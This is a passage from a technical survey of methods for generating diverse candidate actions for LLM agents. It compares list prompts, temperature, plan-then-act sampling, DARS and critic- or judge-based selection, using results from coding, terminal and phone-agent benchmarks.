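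The prompt can be varied in almost any way. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists several prompting methods for diversity, including inserting random strings and changing the language of the prompt. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that varying the language in which the model reasons led to broader coverage of cultural knowledge and values. For an agent, naming a strategy in the prompt is safer, because a random string does not indicate a different command to run.

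### Planners that ask for a list

A planner that runs at temperature 0 cannot get different actions from independent sampling, since every call returns the same action. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) instead prompt the model in each state for a list of up to K unique actions that are most likely to be the best next step. The prompt includes the allowed actions, and the model returns its reasoning and its chosen actions through a structured function call. Further calls predict the result of each action and estimate the value of the resulting state.

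The example settings are four actions per state and a depth of three, which gives up to 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 simulated moves. If two of the first four actions are the same, 21 of those moves are duplicates. The program stores the results of earlier calls and reuses them for identical text, but it would still simulate two wordings of the same action separately. In five text-based environments, the planner had a higher average return than an agent with the same learned facts but no lookahead, though the difference was negligible in one.

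Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, use two calls to get 1 to 8 distinct actions from the model. The first call only analyses the situation. The second receives that analysis and returns one action per numbered line. The prompt tells the model to copy object names exactly from what it has observed, not to repeat an action that has just failed, and to leave out redundant candidates. When several visible objects could be the right one, the model should list an action for each.

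A language model then predicts the outcome of every candidate, another call scores them all, and a last call chooses the action. The table shows how many tasks the agent, using the open model Gemma-4-26B-A4B, completed in a single trial at each limit on the number of candidates. ScienceWorld is a text game of simple science experiments.

| Maximum candidates | ALFWorld (134 tasks) | ScienceWorld (90 tasks) |
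|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 39 |
| 2 | 80 | 35 |
| 4 | 83 | 36 |
| 8 | 88 | 42 |
| 16 | 86 | 38 |

Raising the limit from one candidate to eight gained seven tasks in one game and three in the other, gains small enough to be chance. Lu and colleagues do not report how many candidates the model returned. A limit of 16 may have produced few more than a limit of eight.

Both prompts set a maximum number of actions rather than a fixed number. At routine steps, only one action makes sense, so requiring eight would force the model to invent seven others.

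### Lists with stated probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also ask the model for the probability of each response in the list. In their ready-made prompt, they ask for five responses sampled from the full distribution, each with a numeric probability. In a variant, they ask only for responses with a probability below 0.10. Lowering this threshold increases diversity without changing the temperature.

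They tested the method on GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. For poems, stories and jokes, they generated 30 responses to each of 100 prompts, five per call. The responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompting. People also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Form of request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
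| One response per call | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Plain list | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| List with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list provided nearly all of the gain. For poems and stories, most of it came from adding the probabilities.

The method also found more correct answers to 40 questions with many possible answers, such as naming a US state, and almost all its answers were still correct. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on mathematics problems written by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which each wrote 1,000. The smaller models' average score on three mathematics tests was 30.6% when the problems were written one per call, 34.3% when they were written in plain lists and 36.1% when they were written with stated probabilities.

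Their most agent-like test was a simulated conversation in which one person asks another to donate to charity. At each turn, the model proposed several replies and the program picked one. This produced donations closer to those of real people than ordinary prompting did. None of the tests involved commands, taps or game moves.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from the probabilities when it compared them with a plain request for all answers, on simple questions with many correct ones. The table shows the share of answers covered when the model could give up to 100.

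| Model and position of the request | Plain list | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, user prompt | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| Llama 8B, user prompt | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 83.0% | 89.3% |

For GPT-4o, the position of the request in the prompt mattered much more than the probabilities. An agent developer can therefore start with a plain list, place the request near the end, and add probabilities only if they increase the number of distinct actions.

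Asking for responses below a probability threshold suits jokes, but an agent's most likely command is often the right one. The program should keep that command as a candidate and use the threshold only to find additional ones. The probabilities the model states are text it generates, not the probabilities with which it would choose each action, so they should not replace a selector.

### Showing an earlier attempt and its outcome

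A prompt can also show the model what happened after its usual action. *DARS* (Aggarwal, Kamal et al., 2025) used this method for a coding agent. The agent first works on an issue until it submits a fix or reaches 50 steps. The program then returns to an early decision in that attempt and shows the model the action it took there and the steps that followed. It prompts the model for an action to replace the old one, not to follow it.

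The model generates three alternatives at T = 0.8. Another call compares them with the old action, rejects any that repeat it or would only make sense after it, and picks the most promising. The agent continues from that action to a second fix, and the program repeats the process at other decisions. The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state.

Branching at every step would take too many model calls, so the program branches only when the agent creates a file, appends to one, edits code or submits. Each of these actions has its own prompt. For an edit, the model analyses what went wrong and suggests an improvement. Before the agent appends to a test script, the model has to think of at least three alternatives. Before the agent submits, the model checks for unintended effects.

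The prompt for creating a file is the simplest. The agent usually creates a script to reproduce the bug, and the prompt is an instruction to find the faulty code first, which is a specific strategy rather than a general request for something different. In a simulation based on completed runs, branching only at file creation raised the share of issues with at least one correct fix from 31.0% to 41.3%, while the average number of steps rose from 27 to 51. Part of that gain would come from any second attempt, whatever the prompt.

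To find out how much of the earlier attempt the model needs to see, Aggarwal and colleagues tried five versions on 20 issues.

| What the prompt shows | At least one correct fix | Correct fix selected |
|---|---|---|
| The old action only | 8 | 5 |
| The next 5 steps as well | 5 | 2 |
| The next 10 steps as well | 8 | 5 |
| A summary of the attempt | 9 | 5 |
| The complete attempt | 10 | 9 |

They conclude that the complete attempt works best, and suggest that five steps show the model an error but not how the attempt ended. The evidence is weak because the test used only 20 issues, and the complete attempt produced a correct fix for only two more of them than the old action alone. They also mention random sampling with no earlier context but report no results for it, so the test cannot show whether feedback is better than sampling again.

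The full evaluation used the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set from the same family as SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, selected the final fix.

| Model | Single attempt | DARS, selected fix | DARS, any correct fix | Cost per issue, single attempt and DARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 37.0% | 43.3% | $0.80, $7.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.7% | 33.0% | 39.0% | $0.58, $9.85 |
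| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.7% | 28.3% | 36.0% | $0.06, $0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | 32.7% | 47.0% | 55.0% | $1.61, $12.24 |

The 47% was the best result for an open-source agent at the time, but these models are now old. All four score much higher than they do with a single attempt, but they also cost much more to run. With Claude, the same money would have paid for seven independent attempts. Aggarwal and colleagues compare DARS with other groups' agents but not with repeated attempts by their own agent, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the prompts.

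Many branches that took different actions at one step still produced the same fix. Claude produced an average of 10.1 fixes per issue, and 6.6 remained after the program removed duplicates. For GPT-4o, the number fell from 8.0 to 4.0.

### When a fine-tuned model ignores the request

All these prompts rely on the model's ability to follow the wording of a request, which agent training can remove. In a typical dataset, every prompt asks for one action, and every response contains exactly one in a fixed format. The model can then reach a low loss without using the request's wording, and training never penalises it for ignoring a different request.

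Suppose a fine-tuned model assigns a probability of 0.999 to the end-of-response token after its first action. Even if asking for eight actions multiplies the odds of continuing by 100, the model still stops after one action 91% of the time.

The program can block the end marker until the list is complete, but this guarantees only the length. The model may pad the list with trivial variants such as `ls`, `ls -l` and `ls -la`. If it repeats its usual action on 80% of the items after the first, a list of eight contains at most 2.4 distinct actions on average.

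A broken format is more dangerous because the model might join several commands with `&&` in its single action field, and a program that treats the field as one candidate could then execute them all. The program should parse proposals separately and reject unrequested combined commands.

None of the studies in this section tested these prompts on a model fine-tuned to produce one action per turn, so the evidence on how often such a model fails is limited and indirect.

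Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at successive stages of training of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after preference training, but it stayed at about 30% when the prompt asked for several poems with a probability for each. SFT therefore does not necessarily destroy a model's ability to offer alternatives. However, Tulu's SFT teaches general instruction following, while an agent's may teach only one kind of response.

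Zhang and colleagues found that asking for lists lowered writing quality, especially in smaller models. The gain in diversity was also 1.5 to 2 times larger in the larger models. Developers often fine-tune small models as agents, so a list prompt will probably help these models less than the published results suggest.

General models already show milder versions of the same failures. Aggarwal and colleagues found that earlier actions biased their models towards making minor changes to a script instead of trying new approaches. DeepSeek R1 and smaller related models also often did not follow the requested output format, so the researchers used GPT-4o to extract the answer.

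Lu and colleagues include an example of normal play in their prompt and warn the model not to copy its one-action format. They evidently expected even a single example to interfere with the request for a list. A fine-tuned agent has trained on thousands of such examples, so the interference may be stronger. They also warn the model against proposing only actions that gather information, which suggests that it can easily fill a list with them.

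Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2025), in *LaMDAgent*, used a general model, GPT-4o at temperature 0, to choose successive training steps for another model. GPT-4o began to choose the same step again and again. They added instructions to explore, but did not report a comparison with and without them.

Before building a search around a fine-tuned model, a developer can repeat the measurements on the saved states with each prompt, and record how many responses parse and how many actions each response lists. Running the same prompts on the model before fine-tuning shows whether the fine-tuning caused a failure.

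### Workarounds for a narrow policy

Asking for one action at a time is the least disruptive option, because each response keeps the format the model was trained on. Varied prompts have the same advantage. The model may still ignore the added text, but it is less likely to produce output the program cannot read. DARS shows the model real feedback instead. Training data for agents often include failed commands followed by a different attempt, so a history that contains a failure resembles that data more than a request for variety does.

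Alternatives may also appear in the model's reasoning. Sha and colleagues' fine-tuned board-game models learned to list every optimal move and then choose the same one each time. A program could extract the other moves from that text, or use a second model to turn them into separate candidates. This works only if the training data contained such reasoning.

When the fine-tuned model cannot produce a useful list of actions, the model from before fine-tuning can propose them instead. It still follows general instructions, although it may know less about the task. If the developer trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to an unchanged model, the program can switch the adapter off to get the proposals, without needing a second model. The fine-tuned model's own first choice should stay among the proposed actions so that the search can fall back on it.

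The fine-tuned model can then score the proposals. The program places each action after the history and adds up the log-probabilities of the action's tokens, without generating any new text. If the model normally reasons before acting, the program has to supply reasoning that fits the action, or the score will be unreliable.

Picking the action with the highest score would undo the diversification, because a policy that gives its usual command a probability of 0.97 will always rank it first. The score is more useful for removing broken commands. Suppose a valid alternative has 12 tokens, the first with a probability of 0.01 and the others with 0.9. Its average loss is 0.7 bits per token. A malformed command with three tokens at 0.001 and nine at 0.9 has an average loss of 2.6 bits per token. A threshold between the two keeps the unusual but valid action and removes the malformed one. A critic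 or judge can then choose among the remaining actions. No study described here has tested this combination, so the developer should compare its coverage with that of the fine-tuned model alone.

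## Choosing between temperature and instructions, or combining them

When a model follows instructions well, asking it for a list usually produces more distinct candidates than raising the temperature. But independent sampling can run in parallel, and at T = 1 it shows how likely the policy is to take each action. A developer can also combine instructions and temperature by having the model write a short plan at a high temperature and then the action at a low one. The best choice for an agent depends on how narrow its policy is and how well it still follows instructions, and fine-tuning can change both.

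### How much a list may repeat itself

For the earlier policy, which gives one command a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, four independent draws at T = 1 contain 1.12 distinct actions on average. If a fraction r of the later items in a list of four repeat the first action, the list contains at most 1 + 3(1 − r) distinct actions on average. The list can therefore contain more distinct actions than the independent draws as long as r is below 96%.

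With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, four draws contain 2.56 distinct actions on average, and the list contains more only if r is below 48%. A list therefore helps most when the policy is narrow, provided the model can still write one, so a developer has to measure r on the fine-tuned model.

Raising the temperature helps the narrow policy less. At T = 1.3, which is about the best setting for the earlier 12-token command, the chance that at least one of four draws is a working alternative rises from 11% to 26%.

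### Prompts and temperature on five chat models

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, compared the two approaches directly on 344 prompts, with five responses per prompt. They sampled each model at three temperatures, up to 2.0 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to 1.0 for the other three models. They also asked for five different responses, either in one list or one at a time with the earlier ones still in the context. Three language models then judged which responses differed in a way that mattered for the task. On a test set of 105 pairs, these judgements correlated closely with people's (0.90 to 0.94).

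The prompts most like an agent's choice of action are 50 practical problems with a fixed set of tools, such as untangling a delicate necklace with a toothpick, hand cream and a few other objects. The table shows the average number of different solutions among five responses.

| Model | Highest temperature | One at a time, "different response" | One at a time, "different strategy" | Plain list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
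| GPT-4o | 1.32 | 1.84 | 2.82 | 3.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.40 | 4.02 | 4.94 | 4.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.84 | 1.54 | 3.04 | 2.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.20 | 3.00 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.98 | 1.30 | 3.00 | 4.52 |

The plain list produced more variety than the highest temperature in all five models, although the two small open models were already varied without it. Asking for a different response, one at a time, did worse than temperature in three models. Asking for a different strategy improved the result in every model. An agent's prompt should therefore specify the kind of difference wanted.

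On mathematics problems, where the judges counted different solution methods, temperature gave the small models more variety than a plain list prompt. Mistral produced 4.44 methods at T = 1 and 2.82 in a plain list, and Llama produced 2.89 and 1.92. Some of this variety probably came from errors. On factual questions with a single correct answer, Mistral averaged 3.68 different answers at T = 1, so on average at least 2.68 were wrong. When Jain and colleagues checked accuracy on the mathematics problems, list prompts gave the most accurate answers for every model except Mistral.

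The results may understate what temperature can do, because all the sampling used top-p at 0.9, which can remove alternatives at any temperature, and the open models never ran above T = 1. The token limit may also have put lists at a disadvantage, since a list of five had to fit into the same 1,024 tokens allowed for each separate response.

### Quality of the later candidates

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* measures how much answer quality drops when a model is asked for a list. The study collected 50 answers per question from 18 open chat models at T = 1 without truncation. Each call asked for one answer, two answers, or as many as the model could give. A reward model (a model trained to rate responses) scored each answer from 1 to 10. The table gives averages on real user requests, with a model chosen at random for each request.

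| Request | Distinct answers among 50 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two answers per call | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 |

Asking for all answers doubled the number of distinct ones but lowered the average quality by a quarter. Quality fell and became more variable from the first answer in a list to the last. On a second set of questions, answers in the long lists were about two-thirds shorter than single answers.

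A lower average does not necessarily harm a search, because the agent executes only one candidate. But a weak selector may pick a poor one. Short lists limit this risk, and a list of four is already short. On the same requests, most of the open models averaged between 4 and 13 answers per call.

### Four prompts at six temperatures

A program can also ask for variety in its prompt and still sample each candidate independently. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) does this to infer a hidden Python function from examples of its inputs and outputs. The program samples 64 candidate functions and groups those that behave alike. It then asks for the hidden function's output on an input where the groups' outputs differ, and repeats this until one group has most of the probability. Different candidates are useful only if one of them is correct, so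 the accuracy of the final function tests both variety and quality.

Their four prompts each request one function but encourage unusual hypotheses to different degrees. One requires the model to first name inputs on which two valid functions would give different outputs, then choose one interpretation. Another states that the same prompt is being sent many times and that the model's answer should be one draw from all the plausible rules.

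Chan and Cotterell tested every prompt at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.3, using 100 problems and six instruction-tuned models. No prompt was best for all the models. Ministral-8B became less accurate above T = 1.1, and Llama 3.2 3B did worst with the shortest prompt. The gap between the best and worst of the 24 combinations of prompt and temperature was 18 percentage points for Ministral, 15 for Llama 3.2 3B and 7 to 12 for the other four models.

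Chance could explain much of the smaller gaps. If the true accuracy were 20% in every setting, 24 independent tests of 100 problems would typically show a gap of about 16 points between the highest and lowest scores. Chance would produce a smaller gap here because every setting used the same problems. A developer should still test prompts and temperatures together on the agent's own model, and will need several hundred states to tell similar settings apart.

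None of these three comparisons included a policy fine-tuned to produce one action per turn. Jain and colleagues and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* tested general chat models on written answers, and Chan and Cotterell tested general instruction-tuned models on short programs. Sha and colleagues raised the temperature of sharply fine-tuned board-game models, which added little entropy, but they did not compare this with list prompts. The advantage of list prompts is therefore well supported for general models, but it is uncertain whether it extends to agents fine-tuned for a narrow task.

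### Keeping the policy's probabilities

When samples are drawn independently at T = 1 without truncation, the share that propose an action estimates the policy's probability of taking it. Voting needs these shares, and some tree searches also use them as a prior, which sets how much of the search each action gets before there are any results.

A list doesn't show what share of the time the model would choose each action, because every distinct action appears once, so all the candidates tie in a vote. A higher temperature makes these shares more equal, but for one-token actions their order stays the same, so a vote still favours the same action.

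If the model provider returns token probabilities, the program can recover the lost information by scoring each candidate under the original prompt. When it has sampled candidates independently from a changed prompt, it can give each one the weight

w(a) = π(a | h) / π(a | h, c)

where h is the history and c is the added text. Suppose the added text makes all four commands equally likely, at 0.25 each. The usual command then gets a weight of 0.97/0.25 = 3.88 and each alternative gets 0.04. With one sample of each, the weights add up to 4, and dividing by that total restores 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

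Chan and Cotterell use weights of this form to correct for the examples they add to the prompt as they learn more about the function. In a test on 100 problems, all six models needed fewer examples with these weights than with equal weights for every candidate. The number fell from 8.8 to 6.3 for Olmo 3 7B and from 14.9 to 13.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy did not change significantly. They scored only the code and ignored the reasoning before it, which worked about as well as the exact calculation.

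The recovered probabilities show which actions the policy is most likely to take, but those actions may be wrong. For all six models, the most probable group of functions was correct far less often than its probability implied. When Chan and Cotterell sampled 112 functions, discarded those that contradicted the first example and took the largest group, that group was correct for only 15 to 22% of problems.

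For a collapsed policy, exact weights would also send nearly all of the search back to the usual command. A simple compromise is to average the policy's probability for each candidate with a uniform probability. With four candidates, the usual command then gets a prior of 0.61 and each alternative 0.13.

### Tokens and waiting time

The table uses the earlier figures of 200 tokens for reasoning and 30 per command, and adds 20 per plan. It assumes 100 tokens per second and leaves out the time to process the history.

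| Method | Output tokens | Writing time |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent draws in parallel | 920 | 2.3 seconds |
| One list | 320 | 3.2 seconds |
| One at a time | 920 | 9.2 seconds |
| Four plans, each followed by reasoning and a command, in parallel | 1,000 | 2.5 seconds |

The list saves even more tokens per distinct action. Independent draws from the 0.97 policy use about 820 tokens for each distinct action, while a list in which half of the later items repeat the first action uses about 130.

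### A hot plan and a cool action

Raising the temperature often changes an action's wording without changing its effect. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) addresses this by generating each response in two stages. The model first writes a short intent, such as a few keywords or a one-line summary, at a high temperature. The program then adds the intent to the prompt, and the model writes the full response at a lower temperature. Changing one word is more likely to change the whole approach in a short intent than in a long response, where it usually changes only the phrasing.

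The entropy of the action has two parts:

H(action) = H(action | plan) + I(action; plan)

The first term is the variety that remains once the plan is fixed, and the second, the mutual information, measures how strongly the action depends on the plan. A low action temperature reduces the first term, which includes spelling mistakes and malformed commands. A high plan temperature can increase the second. But if the model writes the same command regardless of the plan, the second term is zero and raising the plan temperature does not make the actions more varied.

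Sampling only the plan at a high temperature also means that fewer tokens are sampled at that temperature. At the junk rate in the earlier example, a 20-token plan and a 30-token command both sampled at T = 1.3 have a 58% chance of containing no junk. If only the plan is sampled at T = 1.3, the chance is 80%, assuming the command, sampled at a lower temperature, contains no junk.

*Intent Factored Generation* also applies the method in smaller steps, with an intent before each step of a mathematical solution or a comment before every one to three lines of code. On mathematics and competitive programming problems, this increased the share of problems that Qwen2.5 models solved at least once in several attempts. Both the method and ordinary sampling had ten random trials to find good temperatures, so unequal tuning does not explain the gain.

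The study also fine-tunes models to write intents. The training data are 556,000 reader comments on 14,000 news articles, with keywords that another model extracted from each comment. These models gave more varied comments of similar quality. But the data contain about 40 different comments per article, so the experiment does not test a policy trained on one action per state.

### Different taps on the same button

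In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to agents by having the model write a strategy before each action. In three of their four environments, they sample the strategy at a temperature of 1.2 and everything after it at 0.7. They observe that sampling the action itself at a high temperature often makes a phone agent tap in slightly different places for the same button, and that some of these taps miss it.

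In one example, a phone agent had to create a note with the file ending .txt. It had entered the name and now needed to open a menu to change the ending from .md. Szot and colleagues sampled 16 actions from the same screenshot. With ordinary sampling, the taps landed at slightly different points on the ending shown in the file name, but tapping there does not change it. With varied strategies, the taps were spread over the dialog box and one of them opened the menu. Many of the others were wrong, so the agent would still need a selector to benefit.

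Programming tests on the model before training showed the same trade-off. Sampling the strategy at a high temperature and the rest of the output at a lower one produced the highest share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, but it lowered the share solved in a single attempt. The method therefore makes an agent worse if the program executes the first candidate without comparing it with others.

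Szot and colleagues designed the method for reinforcement learning. The table shows single-attempt success on new tasks after training.

| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With varied strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone tasks | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household tasks in text | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Calls to simulated apps | 49.3% | 66.6% |

Both versions wrote a strategy before acting, so the gains come from mixing temperatures and from sometimes showing the model strategies that had failed or succeeded earlier. In a separate test on hard programming problems, mixing temperatures worked better than using a single temperature, whether high or low. Asking for a strategy without either technique made little difference.

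These gains do not measure what the method adds to a search after training. The models were also general instruction-following or reasoning models, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, hardly benefited. An agent fine-tuned on a narrow task might ignore its plan. To check, a developer can insert several hand-written plans into the same saved state and sample the command at T = 0.7. If the command stays the same across plans, raising the plan's temperature won't make the agent's actions more diverse.

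### Four candidates for a coding agent

Suppose a fine-tuned coding agent writes one command per turn, and a judge chooses among four candidates. A test has just stopped with "KeyError 'pos'", and all four commands sampled at T = 1 rerun the tests. The first candidate should be this usual command, but the other three have to be generated by a method other than sampling at T = 1.

The developer should try a list first, because it uses few tokens and is easy to test. The prompt asks for up to three other commands, each investigating a different cause of the error. The response then takes 520 output tokens, 230 for the usual command and 290 for the others, compared with 920 for four independent draws. If most responses parse and the commands differ in effect across the saved states, the list is the best choice for this agent.

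If the agent returns a single command or three versions of the same one, the next option is to have the model write a plan before the command. In each of three parallel calls, the model writes a one-line plan at T = 1.2 and the rest of its response at T = 0.7. One plan might be to print the code around the failing line, another to find where the package sets `pos`, and a third to run the failing test alone. Each response still contains one command in the usual format.

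Three plans sampled at a high temperature can still be the same. In that case, the developer can have the model from before fine-tuning list three different plans in a single call, and have the fine-tuned agent write a command for each. This uses the general model's ability to produce a list and keeps the commands in the format the agent learned. Neither Szot and colleagues nor *Intent Factored Generation* tested this method. It fails if the agent ignores the plans, so the hand-written plans are a useful check here too.

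Raising the temperature alone is the weakest option for this agent, because its policy is narrow and its commands are long. It is the better method when actions are short and come from a fixed list, when a vote or a search prior depends on the policy's frequencies, or when higher temperatures produce more distinct commands before commands start to break. It also suits a model that doesn't follow instructions but whose outputs still vary somewhat.

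Asking for one action at a time is slower, but worthwhile when the program can give the model new information between calls, such as the result of a failed attempt. Otherwise, a list or parallel plans will usually produce the four candidates sooner.

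## What more diverse candidates add to search over actions

Choosing among several candidates has raised success rates in software, terminal and phone tasks, in one case from 22.8% to 32.4%. But most experiments add samples or improve the selector, and only a few change how varied the candidates are while keeping the number of samples the same.

### Coverage and the selector's accuracy

Suppose every action in a state is either good or bad, and the policy puts a total probability q on the good ones. The program draws K candidates independently. If r is the chance that the selector picks a good candidate when there is at least one, the agent executes a good action with probability

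P = [1 − (1 − q)^K] · r

The part in brackets is the coverage. Without search, the probability is q, so search helps only when r is greater than q divided by the coverage. The table shows the results for eight draws.

| q (no search) | Coverage in 8 draws | Good action executed, r = 0.75 | Good action executed, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| 4% | 27.9% | 20.9% | 13.9% |
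| 30% | 94.2% | 70.7% | 47.1% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 75.0% | 50.0% |

More diversity helps most in the top rows. A new prompt or training method that raises q from 0.01 to 0.04 raises coverage from 7.7% to 27.9%, and the original policy would need about 33 draws to match that. At q = 0.6, coverage is already almost complete, so extra variety adds almost nothing, and a selector that is right half the time makes the agent worse.

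The selector's accuracy also depends on the candidates, because each additional bad action is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a set contains one good action, and the selector prefers each bad action to the good one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Then its accuracy r is 90% with one bad action, 73% with three and 48% with seven. A set of eight distinct candidates would need about 1.5 times the coverage of a set of four for the selector to pick a good action equally often.

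### One-step lookahead with a trained critic

Zainullina and colleagues tested one-step lookahead on 50 random problems from SWE-bench Verified, using a coding agent that ran on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B. They trained a critic, starting from Llama 3.1 70B, on 80,000 successful and failed attempts. The program drew four candidates per step at T = 0.9. If an attempt ended without submitting a fix, it restarted the attempt, up to ten times.

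| Method | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Lookahead with 4 candidates | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of 5 whole attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Lookahead and best of 5 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Lookahead raised the fine-tuned model's success rate by 9.6 percentage points. Each Qwen lookahead figure has a standard error of about one point over ten runs, which reflects variation between runs on the same 50 problems but not the choice of problems. On the full benchmark, lookahead was tested only in combination with picking the best of 15 attempts. With eight candidates per step, this combination solved 40.8% of the problems, then the best result for an open-weight model.

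A gain of this size needs only a modest improvement at each important step. If success depended on three independent decisions, the chance of getting each one right would have to rise from 61% to 69%.

For the fine-tuned model, lookahead worked as well as choosing among five whole attempts, which takes about five times as much computation as a single attempt. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, so they probably correct different failures.

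Lookahead also helped the agent solve some problems it had always failed before. With more whole attempts, however, the agent without lookahead got closer to matching the number of problems solved at least once with lookahead. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing more reliably among actions the policy already proposes, and less from finding new ones.

### The number of candidates and the temperature

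In an earlier version of this work, Nebius kept the number of candidates at four and changed only the temperature. The agent did best at about T = 0.9. The quality of the actions fell quickly at higher temperatures, which the researchers had expected to help by letting the search explore more. At T = 0.9, using more than four candidates did not improve the results further.

Zainullina and colleagues later varied both the temperature and the number of candidates. Success at first rose with the number of candidates at every temperature, then levelled off at eight. Higher temperatures helped most when there were few candidates. With many candidates, temperature mattered little unless it was very low.

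The coverage formula predicts this pattern. If a higher temperature raises q from 0.2 to 0.3, coverage rises from 36% to 51% with two candidates, but only from 83% to 94% with eight. A developer who can sample only two or three candidates therefore has more to gain from making them different.

The two versions differ on whether more than four candidates help, perhaps because they used different critics. The earlier critic was trained on about 21,000 attempts, and the later one on nearly four times as many. Zainullina and colleagues think that the gains stop at eight candidates because the critic cannot distinguish them well enough. They also found that lookahead raised the critic's predicted values in attempts that later failed. Picking the highest-scoring candidate favours actions that the critic overrates, and a larger set is more likely to contain one.

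### Untrained judges on terminal tasks

Nebius also prompted GPT-4o to judge the candidates, which worked no better than no search. Bhandari and colleagues got better results by using newer models as judges, without training them to select. Their agents worked on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose among the candidates at every turn. The table shows average success over four attempts per task, combined across the two judges.

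| Candidates per turn | Qwen3.6-35B | K2-Horizon-375B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 77.9% |
| 8 | 55.2% | 76.7% |

Two candidates gave about the same result as one, possibly because good alternatives were rare at the steps that mattered. If their total probability is 4%, two draws include at least one of them only about 8% of the time.

The two agents improved in different ways. With eight candidates, the share of Qwen's attempts that ended in a wrong answer fell from 44.9% to 34.6%. K2-Horizon submitted wrong answers about as often as before. Its gain of 4.6 points with four candidates came almost entirely from a drop, from 6.4% to 2.1%, in the share of attempts that ran out of context or stopped with an error.

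Both agents also got stuck less often. On 36 difficult tasks, the share of attempts in which Qwen kept repeating a failed command fell from 42% to about 25%. An ordinary candidate is enough to avoid such a loop if it does something else, so some variety can be useful even when the candidates don't include the best possible action.

Agents with a judge wrote 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens per attempt as those without one, although they finished in 40 to 50% fewer turns. These token counts exclude the history that the judge had to read at every turn. Bhandari and colleagues did not compare using a judge with using the same number of tokens on whole attempts.

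The judges were also stronger than the agents. In public tests with another agent program, both judges solved more than 80% of the tasks themselves. They wrote 67,000 to 125,000 tokens per attempt, while the agents without search wrote 50,000 to 72,000. A developer who can afford such a judge should also test it as the agent, because it may do better choosing its own actions.

Bhandari and colleagues used the same temperature (1.0) and top-p (0.95) throughout, so their experiment does not show what more diverse candidates would add. Some of the extra samples may also have been duplicates that a higher top-p would have avoided.

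### Different selectors with the same candidates

Fan and colleagues gave several selectors the same nine candidate actions at each step to separate the selector's contribution from that of the candidates. Their own method, Bel, draws each tap on a copy of the screenshot. A decision model called Jev then estimates the probability that the action is correct. Bel replaces the greedy action only if that action's probability is below a threshold and another candidate's is higher by a set margin.

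They tested two models with 3 billion parameters, the general model Qwen2.5-VL-3B and GUI-R1-3B, a screen agent trained from it. The table shows the share of correct steps, averaged over six sets of recorded phone, web and desktop tasks.

| Selector | GUI-R1-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (greedy action) | 60.7% | 46.7% |
| Majority vote | 61.5% | 48.3% |
| GUI-Critic-R1, a trained critic | 61.9% | 53.0% |
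| Qwen3-VL-235B as judge | 62.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B as judge | 62.8% | 54.3% |
| Bel | 65.4% | 58.8% |

With the same candidates, the gain for GUI-R1-3B depended on the selector, ranging from 0.8 points with a vote to 4.7 with Bel. The larger Qwen judge did no better than the smaller one, and the selector's input mattered more than its size. Jev recovered significantly less of the gain when it received the screenshot and the tap's coordinates without the tap marked on the image.

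The threshold and margin protect correct greedy actions from the selector's mistakes. Always executing the highest-scoring candidate gave no better accuracy than this rule and changed far more steps. A developer who adds unusual candidates can use a similar rule to keep the agent's usual action unless there is strong evidence against it.

Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, also improve the selector and leave the agent unchanged. They fine-tune a model to score all of a phone agent's candidates in one pass. During training, the model also learns to predict an internal representation of the next screen, so that its scores reflect what each action will do. Choosing better among the same candidates raised success by up to 11.6% on recorded tasks and 47.0% on live ones, compared with the agents without a world model.

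### Phone agents with few alternatives

On phones, even a very good selector may have little to choose from. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, tested world models, which predict what an action will do before the agent executes it. Some described the next screen in words, and others produced an image of it. A judge then compared the predicted results of the candidate actions.

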